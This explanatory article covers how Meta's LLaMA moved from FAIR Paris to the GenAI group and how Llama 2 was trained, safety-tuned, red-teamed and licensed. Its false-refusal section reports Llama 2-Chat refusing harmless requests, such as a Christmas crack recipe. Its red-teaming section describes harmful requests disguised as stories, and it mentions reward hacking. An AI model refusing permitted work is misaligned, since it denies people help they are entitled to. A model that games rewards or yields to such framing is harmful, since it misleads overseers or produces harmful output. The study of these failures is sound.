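# From FAIR Paris to Meta GenAI: the handover of LLaMA and the release of Llama 2

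## How LLaMA passed from FAIR Paris to Meta's product group

LLaMA is a family of language models, programs that write by predicting the next piece of a text. Meta released it to researchers on 24 February 2023. A team in the Paris office of Meta's research lab, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), did most of the work. Three days after the release, Meta announced a product group for generative AI, which became known as GenAI. In July 2023 the group published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Hugo Touvron is first author of the papers on both models. Papers and company announcements document part of the handover. Much of the rest comes from interviews with researchers who took part and from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

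### FAIR and its place in the company

Meta, then called Facebook, founded FAIR in 2013. According to The Spokesman-Review, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had hired the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab. FAIR's researchers largely chose their own projects. Ross Taylor, a former researcher there, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the lab was "always a very bottom up organization". Taylor thought OpenAI had got ahead by working top-down, with its management betting on language models early and committing the company to them.

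Until June 2022 FAIR belonged to a central AI organisation that also served Meta's products. Meta then broke up the organisation because, according to Meta (2022), the central structure had made it hard to build AI deeply into the products. The teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection moved to product engineering. FAIR joined Reality Labs Research, part of the division responsible for virtual and augmented reality. Its mission of open fundamental research was unchanged, and its leaders were Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun. When the Paris team trained LLaMA that winter, it was therefore in a different division from the engineers who put AI into Facebook's feed.

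### What the Paris team built

A language model like LLaMA is a large neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers call the learned values weights, and anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can run the model. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and nobody has tuned it to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests.

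*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four base models. A GPU-hour here is one hour of work by one A100, the Nvidia chip the team used to train them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 |
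| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 |

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built the model Chinchilla, worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger network and more text. Their recipe gives a model of 10 billion parameters about 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The LLaMA team objected that the recipe covers only the cost of training. Running a model also costs money every time somebody uses it, and a small model is cheaper to run. Their main idea was that training a small model on far more text than the recipe calls for can therefore save money overall. They found that LLaMA-7B was still improving after a trillion tokens. The largest LLaMA was trained at almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest at about seven times that ratio.

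Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher who later worked with Touvron on Llama 2, described this on the podcast Latent Space in 2024 as escaping "the Chinchilla trap". He thought the LLaMA team could have reported better results in their paper but chose to make a model that other people would use.

LLaMA is a transformer, the standard neural network design for text, with improvements that the team took from GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo. All the training text came from publicly available collections. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the mixture, and the rest was code, Wikipedia in 20 languages, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Training the 65B model took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 GPUs.

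LLaMA-13B ran on a single graphics chip and beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has more than ten times as many parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. LLaMA-65B was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind but trailed them on MMLU, scoring 63.4% against 67.5% for Chinchilla and 69.3% for PaLM, perhaps because its training data contained few books. These results are long out of date as a measure of ability. Epoch AI's *LLaMA-7B* page now ranks the smallest LLaMA model 237th of 248.

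LLaMA was not ready to be a product for two reasons. First, it was a set of base models, and the team ran only one brief experiment in tuning the largest to follow instructions. Second, the team measured harmful output but did not try to reduce it. An automatic toxicity score rose with model size, and it rose most when the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, from 0.081 for the 7B model to 0.141 for the 65B.

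The licence was the other obstacle. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the weights only for noncommercial research, and approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial labs case by case. Because the licence ruled out commercial use, LLaMA was not open source in the usual sense, though some reporters called it that. Wagner and Bass (2023) reported that Meta was not using LLaMA in its own products at the time either.

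### OPT, Galactica and the competition for chips

Before LLaMA, in 2022, a mostly American team at FAIR published OPT-175B, a large language model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meanwhile researchers in Paris began work on smaller models, and the teams competed for computing power, according to a September 2023 story in The Information, a technology news site. The Paris researchers felt that the OPT team got more than its share, and the disputes went up the chain of command. Bordes, who headed FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before LLaMA's release, burnt out from working California hours. Meta eventually dropped OPT and moved members of both teams to Llama 2. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023) reproduces the opening of the story, and McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* summarizes it more fully.

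The Information's sources had direct knowledge of events, and some of the researchers it described had quit in bitterness, so its account probably favors the Paris side of the quarrel. Still, the shortage of computing resources is well supported. Pineau told The Information that leaders from different parts of the business divided up these resources roughly every month, and she acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others. Fortune (2023), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that Meta as a whole had fallen behind on the hardware and software for its AI plans.

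The Paris team may have been short of machines earlier, but the published figures show that it got them for its final training runs. The LLaMA team estimated that OPT-175B took about 809,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip. LLaMA-65B alone took a quarter more than that, and the four LLaMA models together took more than twice as much. The rival teams also cooperated to some extent. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues thank Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, listed first and second on the OPT paper, for help with removing duplicate text from the data.

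A third group at Meta had built Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, who led the research in a team of seven or eight, told Lambert that language models were not a priority for the company at all at the time. Meta put a public demo online in November 2022 and took it down after three days, amid criticism that the model invented facts and citations. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's debut.

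Scialom, who was on the Galactica team, told Latent Space that Meta's leaders now wanted a ChatGPT of their own as soon as possible. He said the team was already preparing Galactica Instruct, a version that followed instructions inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. A user could ask it to swap two columns of a table, or to find a paper on some subject and insert the citation. He said the backlash against the original Galactica kept Meta from releasing it, but that it was the company's first annotation project for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer.

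That experience mattered in an argument inside Meta early in 2023. By Taylor's account, many senior people there considered reinforcement learning a dead end and wanted to tune chat models on example answers alone. The Galactica researchers, "quite scarred by hallucinations", disagreed, and went on to lead this later stage of training for the Llama models. Taylor and Scialom are describing their own project's importance, which is a reason for some caution, but the author list of the Llama 2 paper supports their accounts.

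### The decision of early 2023

The New York Times (2023), which also relied on unnamed people, is the main source for how Meta's management decided to release LLaMA and reorganise. About six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun told Zuckerberg in the lunch queue at headquarters that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and also build an assistant that could act for people on the internet. LeCun had long argued that Meta should publish its models so that outside developers would improve them and Meta would catch up faster. Zuckerberg told LeCun at dinner that he agreed.

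The Paris team had a model called Genesis almost ready and wanted to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy staff resisted. They reminded Zuckerberg of the years of trouble over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open approach could draw regulators who were already pursuing the company. Zuckerberg settled the matter at a meeting in late January. Parts of Meta would reorganise, hundreds of employees would move, and executives would get weekly reports on progress in AI. Genesis became LLaMA, and Meta released it to approved researchers within about a month. (Somebody leaked the weights within days.)

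LLaMA was a set of base models, though The New York Times described Genesis as a bot that was pretty much ready to go. Some of the models may well have been unfinished at the time of the January meeting, since training ran from December 2022 to February 2023, according to Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*.

On 27 February, Zuckerberg announced on Facebook and Instagram that Meta was creating "a new top-level product group" to "turbocharge" its work on generative AI. The group would first build "creative and expressive tools" and in the longer term develop "AI personas" to help people. He mentioned chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, image filters and advertising formats on Instagram, and experiments with video. The group's head was Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*.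 Al-Dahle reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. This reporting line was the real change, because it put language models on the product side of the company, two steps below Zuckerberg.

Meta's announcement gave more detail about products than about people. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, wrote that the group would begin with dozens of employees from teams across the company, but did not name the teams. Axios reported that researchers working on longer-term questions would stay outside the group and continue to publish. In principle, GenAI would make products and FAIR would do research. Neither Barinka nor Axios said which of the two would develop the next LLaMA.

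By late June, GenAI had hundreds of people and had received more than 2,000 internal applications. Meta was also shifting hardware to it from research. The figures are from The Wall Street Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg was early in AI* (2023), as summarised in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. McKay adds that several of the group's members came from FAIR.

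The date when the language model researchers left FAIR can only be inferred. In February the LLaMA model card listed "The FAIR team of Meta AI" as the developer, and in July the Llama 2 paper gave the affiliation "GenAI, Meta". The model line therefore changed hands during those five months, and the researchers probably moved at different times. An affiliation on a title page is weak evidence of where any one of them was working in, for instance, April.

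### Who worked on both models

The author lists are a firmer test of whether "handover" is the right word. *LLaMA* has 14 authors, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) has 68. The 14 divide as follows.

| In the Llama 2 paper | Authors of LLaMA |
|---|---|
| Authors again (6) | Hugo Touvron, Thibaut Lavril, Xavier Martinet, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Naman Goyal, Aurelien Rodriguez |
| Thanked for helping to start the work (4) | Armand Joulin, Edouard Grave, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix |
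| Not mentioned as contributors (4) | Gautier Izacard, Baptiste Rozière, Eric Hambro, Faisal Azhar |

Ten of the 14 thus had some acknowledged part in Llama 2, but the new paper was mostly the work of other people. More of its authors came from Galactica than from LLaMA. Eight of the nine people who wrote the Galactica paper signed Llama 2, among them Scialom, Taylor and Robert Stojnic, who managed the tuning team. At least two OPT authors, Moya Chen and Naman Goyal, signed as well, and Goyal was also an author of LLaMA. This is consistent with The Information's report that Meta put the rival teams together. A missing name is harder to interpret, since the person may have left Meta, stayed in FAIR or worked on something else. Six of LLaMA's authors had left or announced that they would by the time of the Wall Street Journal's article.

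Touvron is the clearest link. He is first author of both papers and a corresponding author on both, one of five for LLaMA and one of two, with Scialom, for Llama 2. The Llama 2 paper notes that he and Scialom contributed equally. It also lists him alphabetically among seven people under "Science and Engineering Leadership", with Guillem Cucurull, Goyal, Louis Martin, Scialom, Ruan Silva and Kevin Stone. A separate list names six people for technical and management leadership. Calling Llama 2 Touvron's project would overstate the evidence, as the hosts of Latent Space did when they introduced Scialom as the person who led it.

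Scialom gave a more modest account on the podcast. "My friends from Paris office created Llama1", he said, and the work on Llama 2 began from there, with the support of the company's leadership. He and Lample, the last author of LLaMA, worked mainly on turning the base model into one that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Lample left to found the French company Mistral and is not an author of Llama 2. The Llama 2 acknowledgements are consistent with this account, describing Lample, Joulin, Grave and Lacroix as members of the original team "who helped get this work started". Scialom was a corresponding author of Llama 2, so the two statements are hardly independent, but neither describes Lample as taking part in the later stages.

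According to the version of Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* that accompanied Llama 2, the new models were trained from January to July 2023. Training therefore began before Meta released LLaMA or announced GenAI, while the researchers involved still belonged to FAIR or to other teams. In February, GenAI took over unfinished work, along with some of the people doing it.

The hardware overlapped too, since Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 on both Meta's Research Super Cluster and its production clusters. They give a power limit of 400 watts per chip for the research cluster and 350 for the production clusters. They list the three released models (7B, 13B and 70B) at 400 watts and a 34B model that Meta held back at 350. This suggests that the product group's first public models were trained on the research cluster.

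## How Llama 2 was trained and tuned for safety

Llama 2 is a set of base models, and Llama 2-Chat consists of the same models tuned for conversation. The base models are similar in design to LLaMA, but most of the tuning was new. Newer models have long since surpassed the scores below, which are now of interest as a record of what Meta knew when it released Llama 2.

### Changes to the base model

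Touvron and colleagues trained every base model on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for the largest LLaMA model. The text again came from public sources and included nothing from Meta's users. The team gave extra weight to the most factual sources, hoping the models would know more and make up less. It also doubled the context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The longer context helps most with long conversations and documents.

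The 34B and 70B models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory. A transformer relates each new token to the earlier ones through many parallel units called attention heads. Normally each head stores its own numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and these can fill the chips' memory when texts are long or many people use the model at once. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. The team tested the method on a 30B model and found that it did about as well as the standard design on most tasks.

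Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for LLaMA-65B, 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

The team left out some websites that held a lot of personal information about private individuals, but it did not filter toxic text. An automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents as at least 50% likely to be toxic. Touvron and colleagues argued that a model trained on such text can be better at detecting hate speech, and that heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to learn safe behavior later, but gave no figures.

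Anyone who used the base models directly risked getting toxic output. On ToxiGen, a test built from toxic and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups, 24.60% of the 70B base model's outputs were toxic, slightly more than the 21.77% for LLaMA-65B. Touvron and colleagues warned developers to deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning.

### Examples and comparisons

Tuning began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. The team started with public collections of such pairs but found many of them poor. Results improved when it set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller number, 27,540 in total, from its own paid annotators. The annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, and they had instructions to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when the two conflicted. For safety examples, they wrote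 prompts that might draw out bad behavior, then wrote the answers the model should give.

The team compared 180 human-written answers with the tuned model's own and found that the model's were often as good. It therefore made more sense to pay people to judge the model's answers than to write more of their own. For safety, the team switched from written examples to judgments after only a few thousand examples.

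An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Some annotators judged helpfulness, and others judged safety under separate instructions. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first of 5,561 and the last of 249,356. Each new version of the model wrote differently from the last, so the team needed new comparisons to keep its measurements accurate.

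The team used the comparisons to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. The team built each from a copy of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. It used two models because the aims can conflict. For example, clear instructions for building a bomb are helpful but unsafe, and a single model would have had to learn both aims from contradictory examples.

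Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here r is a score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin m depends on the annotator's rating, and in one variant it was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker ratings. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. With no margin the loss is 0.31, and training does little to widen the gap. With a margin of 3 the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores further apart when the annotator strongly prefers one answer.

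The margin raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest helpfulness pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. The final safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55.3% of near ties, where guessing would give 50%. Touvron and colleagues argued that the clear cases matter most for improving the chat model.

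### Five rounds of reinforcement learning

With the reward models in place, the team used RLHF to train five successive versions of the chat model. Until the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling, in which the current 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best one became a new training example. The smaller chat models trained on answers selected from the 70B model and so picked up some of its ability.

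Repeated rounds of tuning sometimes damaged older skills. The third version was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones, apparently because it had been trained only on samples from the second. The team then added the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data and said this fixed the problem.

Finally, the team applied proximal policy optimization (PPO) to the model produced by rejection sampling. In PPO, the model writes one answer to a prompt, the reward models score it, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next answers, whereas in rejection sampling one fixed version writes a whole set of answers before any training takes place. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so a full run lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

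The early chat models also stopped following standing instructions after a few turns. When told at the start to act as a certain person, they reliably mentioned the role in the second turn, but only 10% of the time by the fourth. After the third round, the team introduced a method called Ghost Attention. They attached an instruction to every user message, had the model write answers, and then trained it on these conversations with the instruction left only at the beginning. In a human evaluation, the model then followed the instruction in every test, up to 20 turns. This made Llama 2-Chat more responsive to a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation.

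### How the two scores became one reward

PPO requires a single score for each answer, so the team chose between the two reward models' scores. They used the safety score if annotators had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They then applied the logit function, log(s / (1 − s)), to the chosen score s, which spreads the scores out and makes those below 0.5 negative and those above it positive.

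| Prompt tagged as risky | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Score that counts | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −2.44 |
| No | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.41 |

The same helpful answer can therefore earn a strong penalty or a strong reward, depending on its safety score. A small difference in that score can change the reward sharply. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets −1.82, and one with 0.16 gets the full +2.20.

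At the cutoff of 0.15, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged in Meta's test set were unsafe, but the model caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. A higher cutoff would have caught more of them but also penalized more harmless answers. Tagging risky prompts partly made up for the missed answers, because the safety score always counted on those prompts.

The team next whitened the logits, which usually means shifting and rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a batch had an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.6, for example, −2.44 would become −2.15 and +2.20 would become +0.75. This keeps the reward on a steady scale, so that it stays in proportion to the final term, a penalty for drifting away from the model that PPO started with:

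final reward = whitened score − β × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. It is multiplied by a weight, β, and subtracted from the reward as a penalty. β was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones, so a divergence of 50 lowers the reward by 0.5 or 0.25. Without this penalty, a model can learn to produce odd answers that get high scores from the reward model but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking.

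### Training on answers to a safety prompt

A chat model gives safer answers if its prompt begins with a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". In safety context distillation, the Llama 2 team put such a line before adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad answers, and recorded the model's responses. The team then trained the model to give the same responses to the prompts alone, so that it would answer safely without the added line. Some of the added text was specific to a category of risk. For criminal requests, the added text instructed the model to refuse, explain that the request broke its policy, and suggest legal alternatives where possible.

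The method could also make good answers worse. When asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model originally explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. After distillation, it lectured the user about stereotypes and didn't mention Nast. The team therefore used distillation only on adversarial prompts, and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one. With this filter, bad answers improved the most and most good ones didn't change. But the filter measured only safety, so a vague answer could still replace a useful one if it scored higher.

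### Red teaming

More than 350 people, including Meta employees, contractors and outside vendors, tried to make the models produce harmful output. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights and other fields. Early versions often complied when testers asked for a song or story on a forbidden subject, or phrased a harmful request in positive, empowering language. Some versions produced a warning that the subject was inappropriate and then supplied the material anyway. The team used the conversations for further training. It also tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described the findings as marginal and mitigated.

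Over several rounds of red-teaming the 7B model, the number of prompts found to produce a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. On average, each new version also rejected 90% of the prompts that had produced violations in earlier rounds. But at 0.45 per hour, a hundred testers would still find 45 such prompts an hour, and a public release exposes a model to far more people. Meta withheld the 34B model for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently.

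### Meta's evaluations

For its main safety test, Meta used about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 623 multi-turn conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant a safety violation, and the majority decided. Llama 2-Chat had a violation rate similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models. Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, had a lower rate than the 34B Llama 2-Chat (3.88% against 4.45%), but partly because it gave short answers that were not much help. Llama 2-Chat did worst on unqualified advice, for instance about medicine or money, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

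Automatic tests showed how much the tuning had changed the 70B model.

| Test | Base model | Llama 2-Chat | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answers both true and informative | 50.18% | 64.14% | 78.46% |
| ToxiGen: toxic outputs | 24.60% | 0.01% | 0.20% |

Touvron and colleagues cautioned that tests like the one behind the toxicity result were mostly designed for base models. They may not cover prompts written to exploit a chat model's weaknesses, or problems that build up over a conversation.

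To measure helpfulness, three raters compared answers to about 4,000 prompts. Against the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, the 70B Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. This was roughly a draw, but not a robust result. Both models had received Meta's system prompt, and when the team removed it for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%. The prompts included no coding, and agreement among the raters was modest, between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

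Meta acknowledged that it had tested the models in English and that its content standards were "likely to be biased towards the Llama 2-Chat models". Meta had written those standards, trained Llama 2-Chat on them and used them to judge competing models. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Llama 2-Chat followed Meta's standards well than that it was safer in general.

### False refusals

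Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far". To see how safety training affected false refusals, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it looks unsafe, they trained six variants of the model with between 0% and 100% of its safety data and the same helpfulness data. The average helpfulness score hardly changed.

On ordinary prompts, false refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from 1 to 8 in roughly 16,000 prompts. The team also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless requests containing alarming words. On these, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or about 57 of the 210. One was a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model responded with a warning about cocaine. These figures are for the experimental variants, and the released models may have had somewhat different rates.

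Independent researchers soon found the same weakness. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 similar questions that are unsafe. They read and classified every answer themselves.

| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
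| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat refused to say where to buy a can of coke or how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues thought this was probably because words such as "kill" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training, so the model reacted to the word regardless of its meaning. They could not check this, because Meta had not published the training data. According to them, Meta removed the system prompt in response to their early results and other criticism. Removing it more than halved the full refusals, and the model still did not fully answer any unsafe question, which suggests that much of the original caution had added little safety, at least on their test.

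Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, reported a much higher figure. They used a language model to turn harmful requests into safe ones that still looked suspicious, and selected about 1,000 difficult cases. The 70B Llama 2-Chat refused 96.0% of them without a system prompt. Llama-3.1-70B, released a year after Llama 2, refused 3.0%. The 96% is weak evidence of how often the model refused everyday requests, because the researchers had chosen prompts that several large models already refused. Cui and colleagues also found that the later Llama models, while refusing fewer safe prompts, answered more of the toxic ones.

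Later studies mostly agree that Meta reduced false refusals, but differ on how much. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, with prompts that gave the model a persona from a social group, and found substantially fewer false refusals in the later Llama models. The change looks smaller on the XSTest questions. Using GPT-4 to judge the answers, Röttger and colleagues had counted full or partial refusals in 16% of Llama 2-Chat's answers without a system prompt. *FalseReject* (2025), which followed the same judging method, recorded 8.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.2% for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

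It is also less clear now that a safe model has to refuse too many safe requests. Across the 32 models in OR-Bench, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between refusing safe requests and complying with harmful ones.

Training methods have changed as well. To reduce false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined safety examples that give the reasons against a request but omit the statement of refusal. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. OpenAI moved away from refusal training between its models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the replacement, which trains a model to give as useful an answer as it safely can.

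## The commercial release with Microsoft and the Responsible Use Guide

Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat for safety knowing that anyone would be able to download it. It had tried to control who got the first LLaMA's weights, but that control lasted a week.

### The leak and the senators' letter

Galactica was one reason for Meta's caution with LLaMA. Goldman's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024) quotes LeCun's explanation on X that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone. This time Meta gave the model to about 4,000 outside researchers, according to The New York Times. On 3 March 2023, seven days after the release, somebody posted a torrent of it on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download large files from one another's computers,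 so there is no central copy for a company to remove.

Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the model, with little effect. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that trying to restrict access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Meta said at the time that it would continue its open research practices, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*.

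On 6 June, the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how Meta had vetted researchers, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering access through an API, which would have kept the weights on its own computers. They requested answers by 15 June.

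The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. Asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. But LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse requests, so this was evidence about missing safety tuning more than about openness. The misuse the senators could cite after three months was also fairly minor. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. Blumenthal and Hawley thought spam and cybercrime would follow.

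Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to everyone.

### The argument inside Meta

The leak had also shown Meta's leaders how much demand there was. Developers and researchers wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, asking them to open the next model. As examples of what such users wanted, Goldman describes a law firm that could train and own a specialised version, and a health care company that could keep control of its data.

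The leaders debated the question in weekly calls. LeCun again argued for a wide release, now with Pineau's support, and they expected it to lower Meta's costs too. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers had come to expect for free. They also worried about Meta's legal position if somebody used the model for hacking. Meta's legal and policy staff had raised similar fears about misuse before the release of the first LLaMA, and its leak had made those fears more concrete.

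By midsummer Zuckerberg had decided to go ahead with the release. LeCun remembered him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." A year later Zuckerberg published a response to the objection about money, arguing that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to closed models.

This account comes mostly from people who supported the release or worked on it. Goldman quotes LeCun, Pineau, Clegg and Al-Dahle by name but does not identify the executives who objected, so it is hard to tell how strong the opposition was or whether it won any concessions.

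### What "preferred partner" meant

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the release on 18 July 2023 at Microsoft Inspire, the company's conference for business partners. In its announcement, Meta (2023) called Microsoft its "preferred partner" for Llama 2. In practice, this meant that Microsoft offered Llama 2 in the model catalogue of Azure, its cloud computing service, and supported it on Windows.

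Azure customers could fine-tune and run the 7B, 13B and 70B models without managing the machines. By default, Microsoft added its own content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, to Meta's safety tuning. It also promised to optimize Llama to run locally on Windows PCs.

The arrangement with Microsoft was not exclusive, and Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also carried Llama 2. In *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*, Axios first reported that only Microsoft had the model at launch, then corrected the story to include Amazon. Meta did not charge for the model, but cloud companies charged for hosted access to it. Neither Meta's announcement nor Microsoft's mentioned any payment between the two.

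Microsoft was already the main backer of OpenAI, having invested at least $10 billion in it, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft said that adding Llama 2 gave developers a choice between "open and frontier models". Offering both made commercial sense because a cloud company earns money from computing whichever model a customer picks. Meta, which had no comparable cloud business, gained a route to corporate customers.

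### The licence, clause by clause

Section 1 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without paying royalties, and it does not limit them to research. Under section 5, developers own the modifications they make. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement.

Section 2 of the Llama 2 license contains its best-known restriction. A company needed separate permission from Meta, which Meta could refuse for any reason, if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023, the calendar month before the release. The count covered all the products of the company and its affiliates, so a firm with 800 million users that month needed permission even for a small experiment with Llama 2. Because the count was fixed at June 2023, a startup that passed 700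 million users in 2025 did not need permission.

The threshold seemed to rule out several of Meta's competitors. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) named TikTok, WeChat and Snapchat, which had reached 750 million users. Microsoft and Amazon were probably above the threshold too and, if so, needed their own agreements with Meta. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) noted that cloud providers often have such agreements, and that it is unclear how far these change the rules on use.

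Section 1 also forbids using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model". A company could train its own version of Llama 2 on answers generated by Llama 2, but it could not use them to train Falcon or a model of its own design. Several other developers, including Anthropic, had similar bans on training with their models' output.

The remaining terms put most of the legal risk on developers using Llama 2. Meta supplied the model "as is", excluded liability for damages such as lost profits, and required developers to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Anyone who sued Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringed their intellectual property would lose the licence.

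Finally, section 1 makes the Acceptable Use Policy part of the contract. Users agree not to break the rules themselves and not to "allow others to" do so. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* covers four areas:

- breaking the law or violating other people's rights, which includes practising medicine or law without a licence and creating malware
- activities that risk death or injury, such as military uses, weapons, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure
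- intentional deception, including fraud, disinformation, spam and fake reviews
- failing to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system

### The dispute over "open source"

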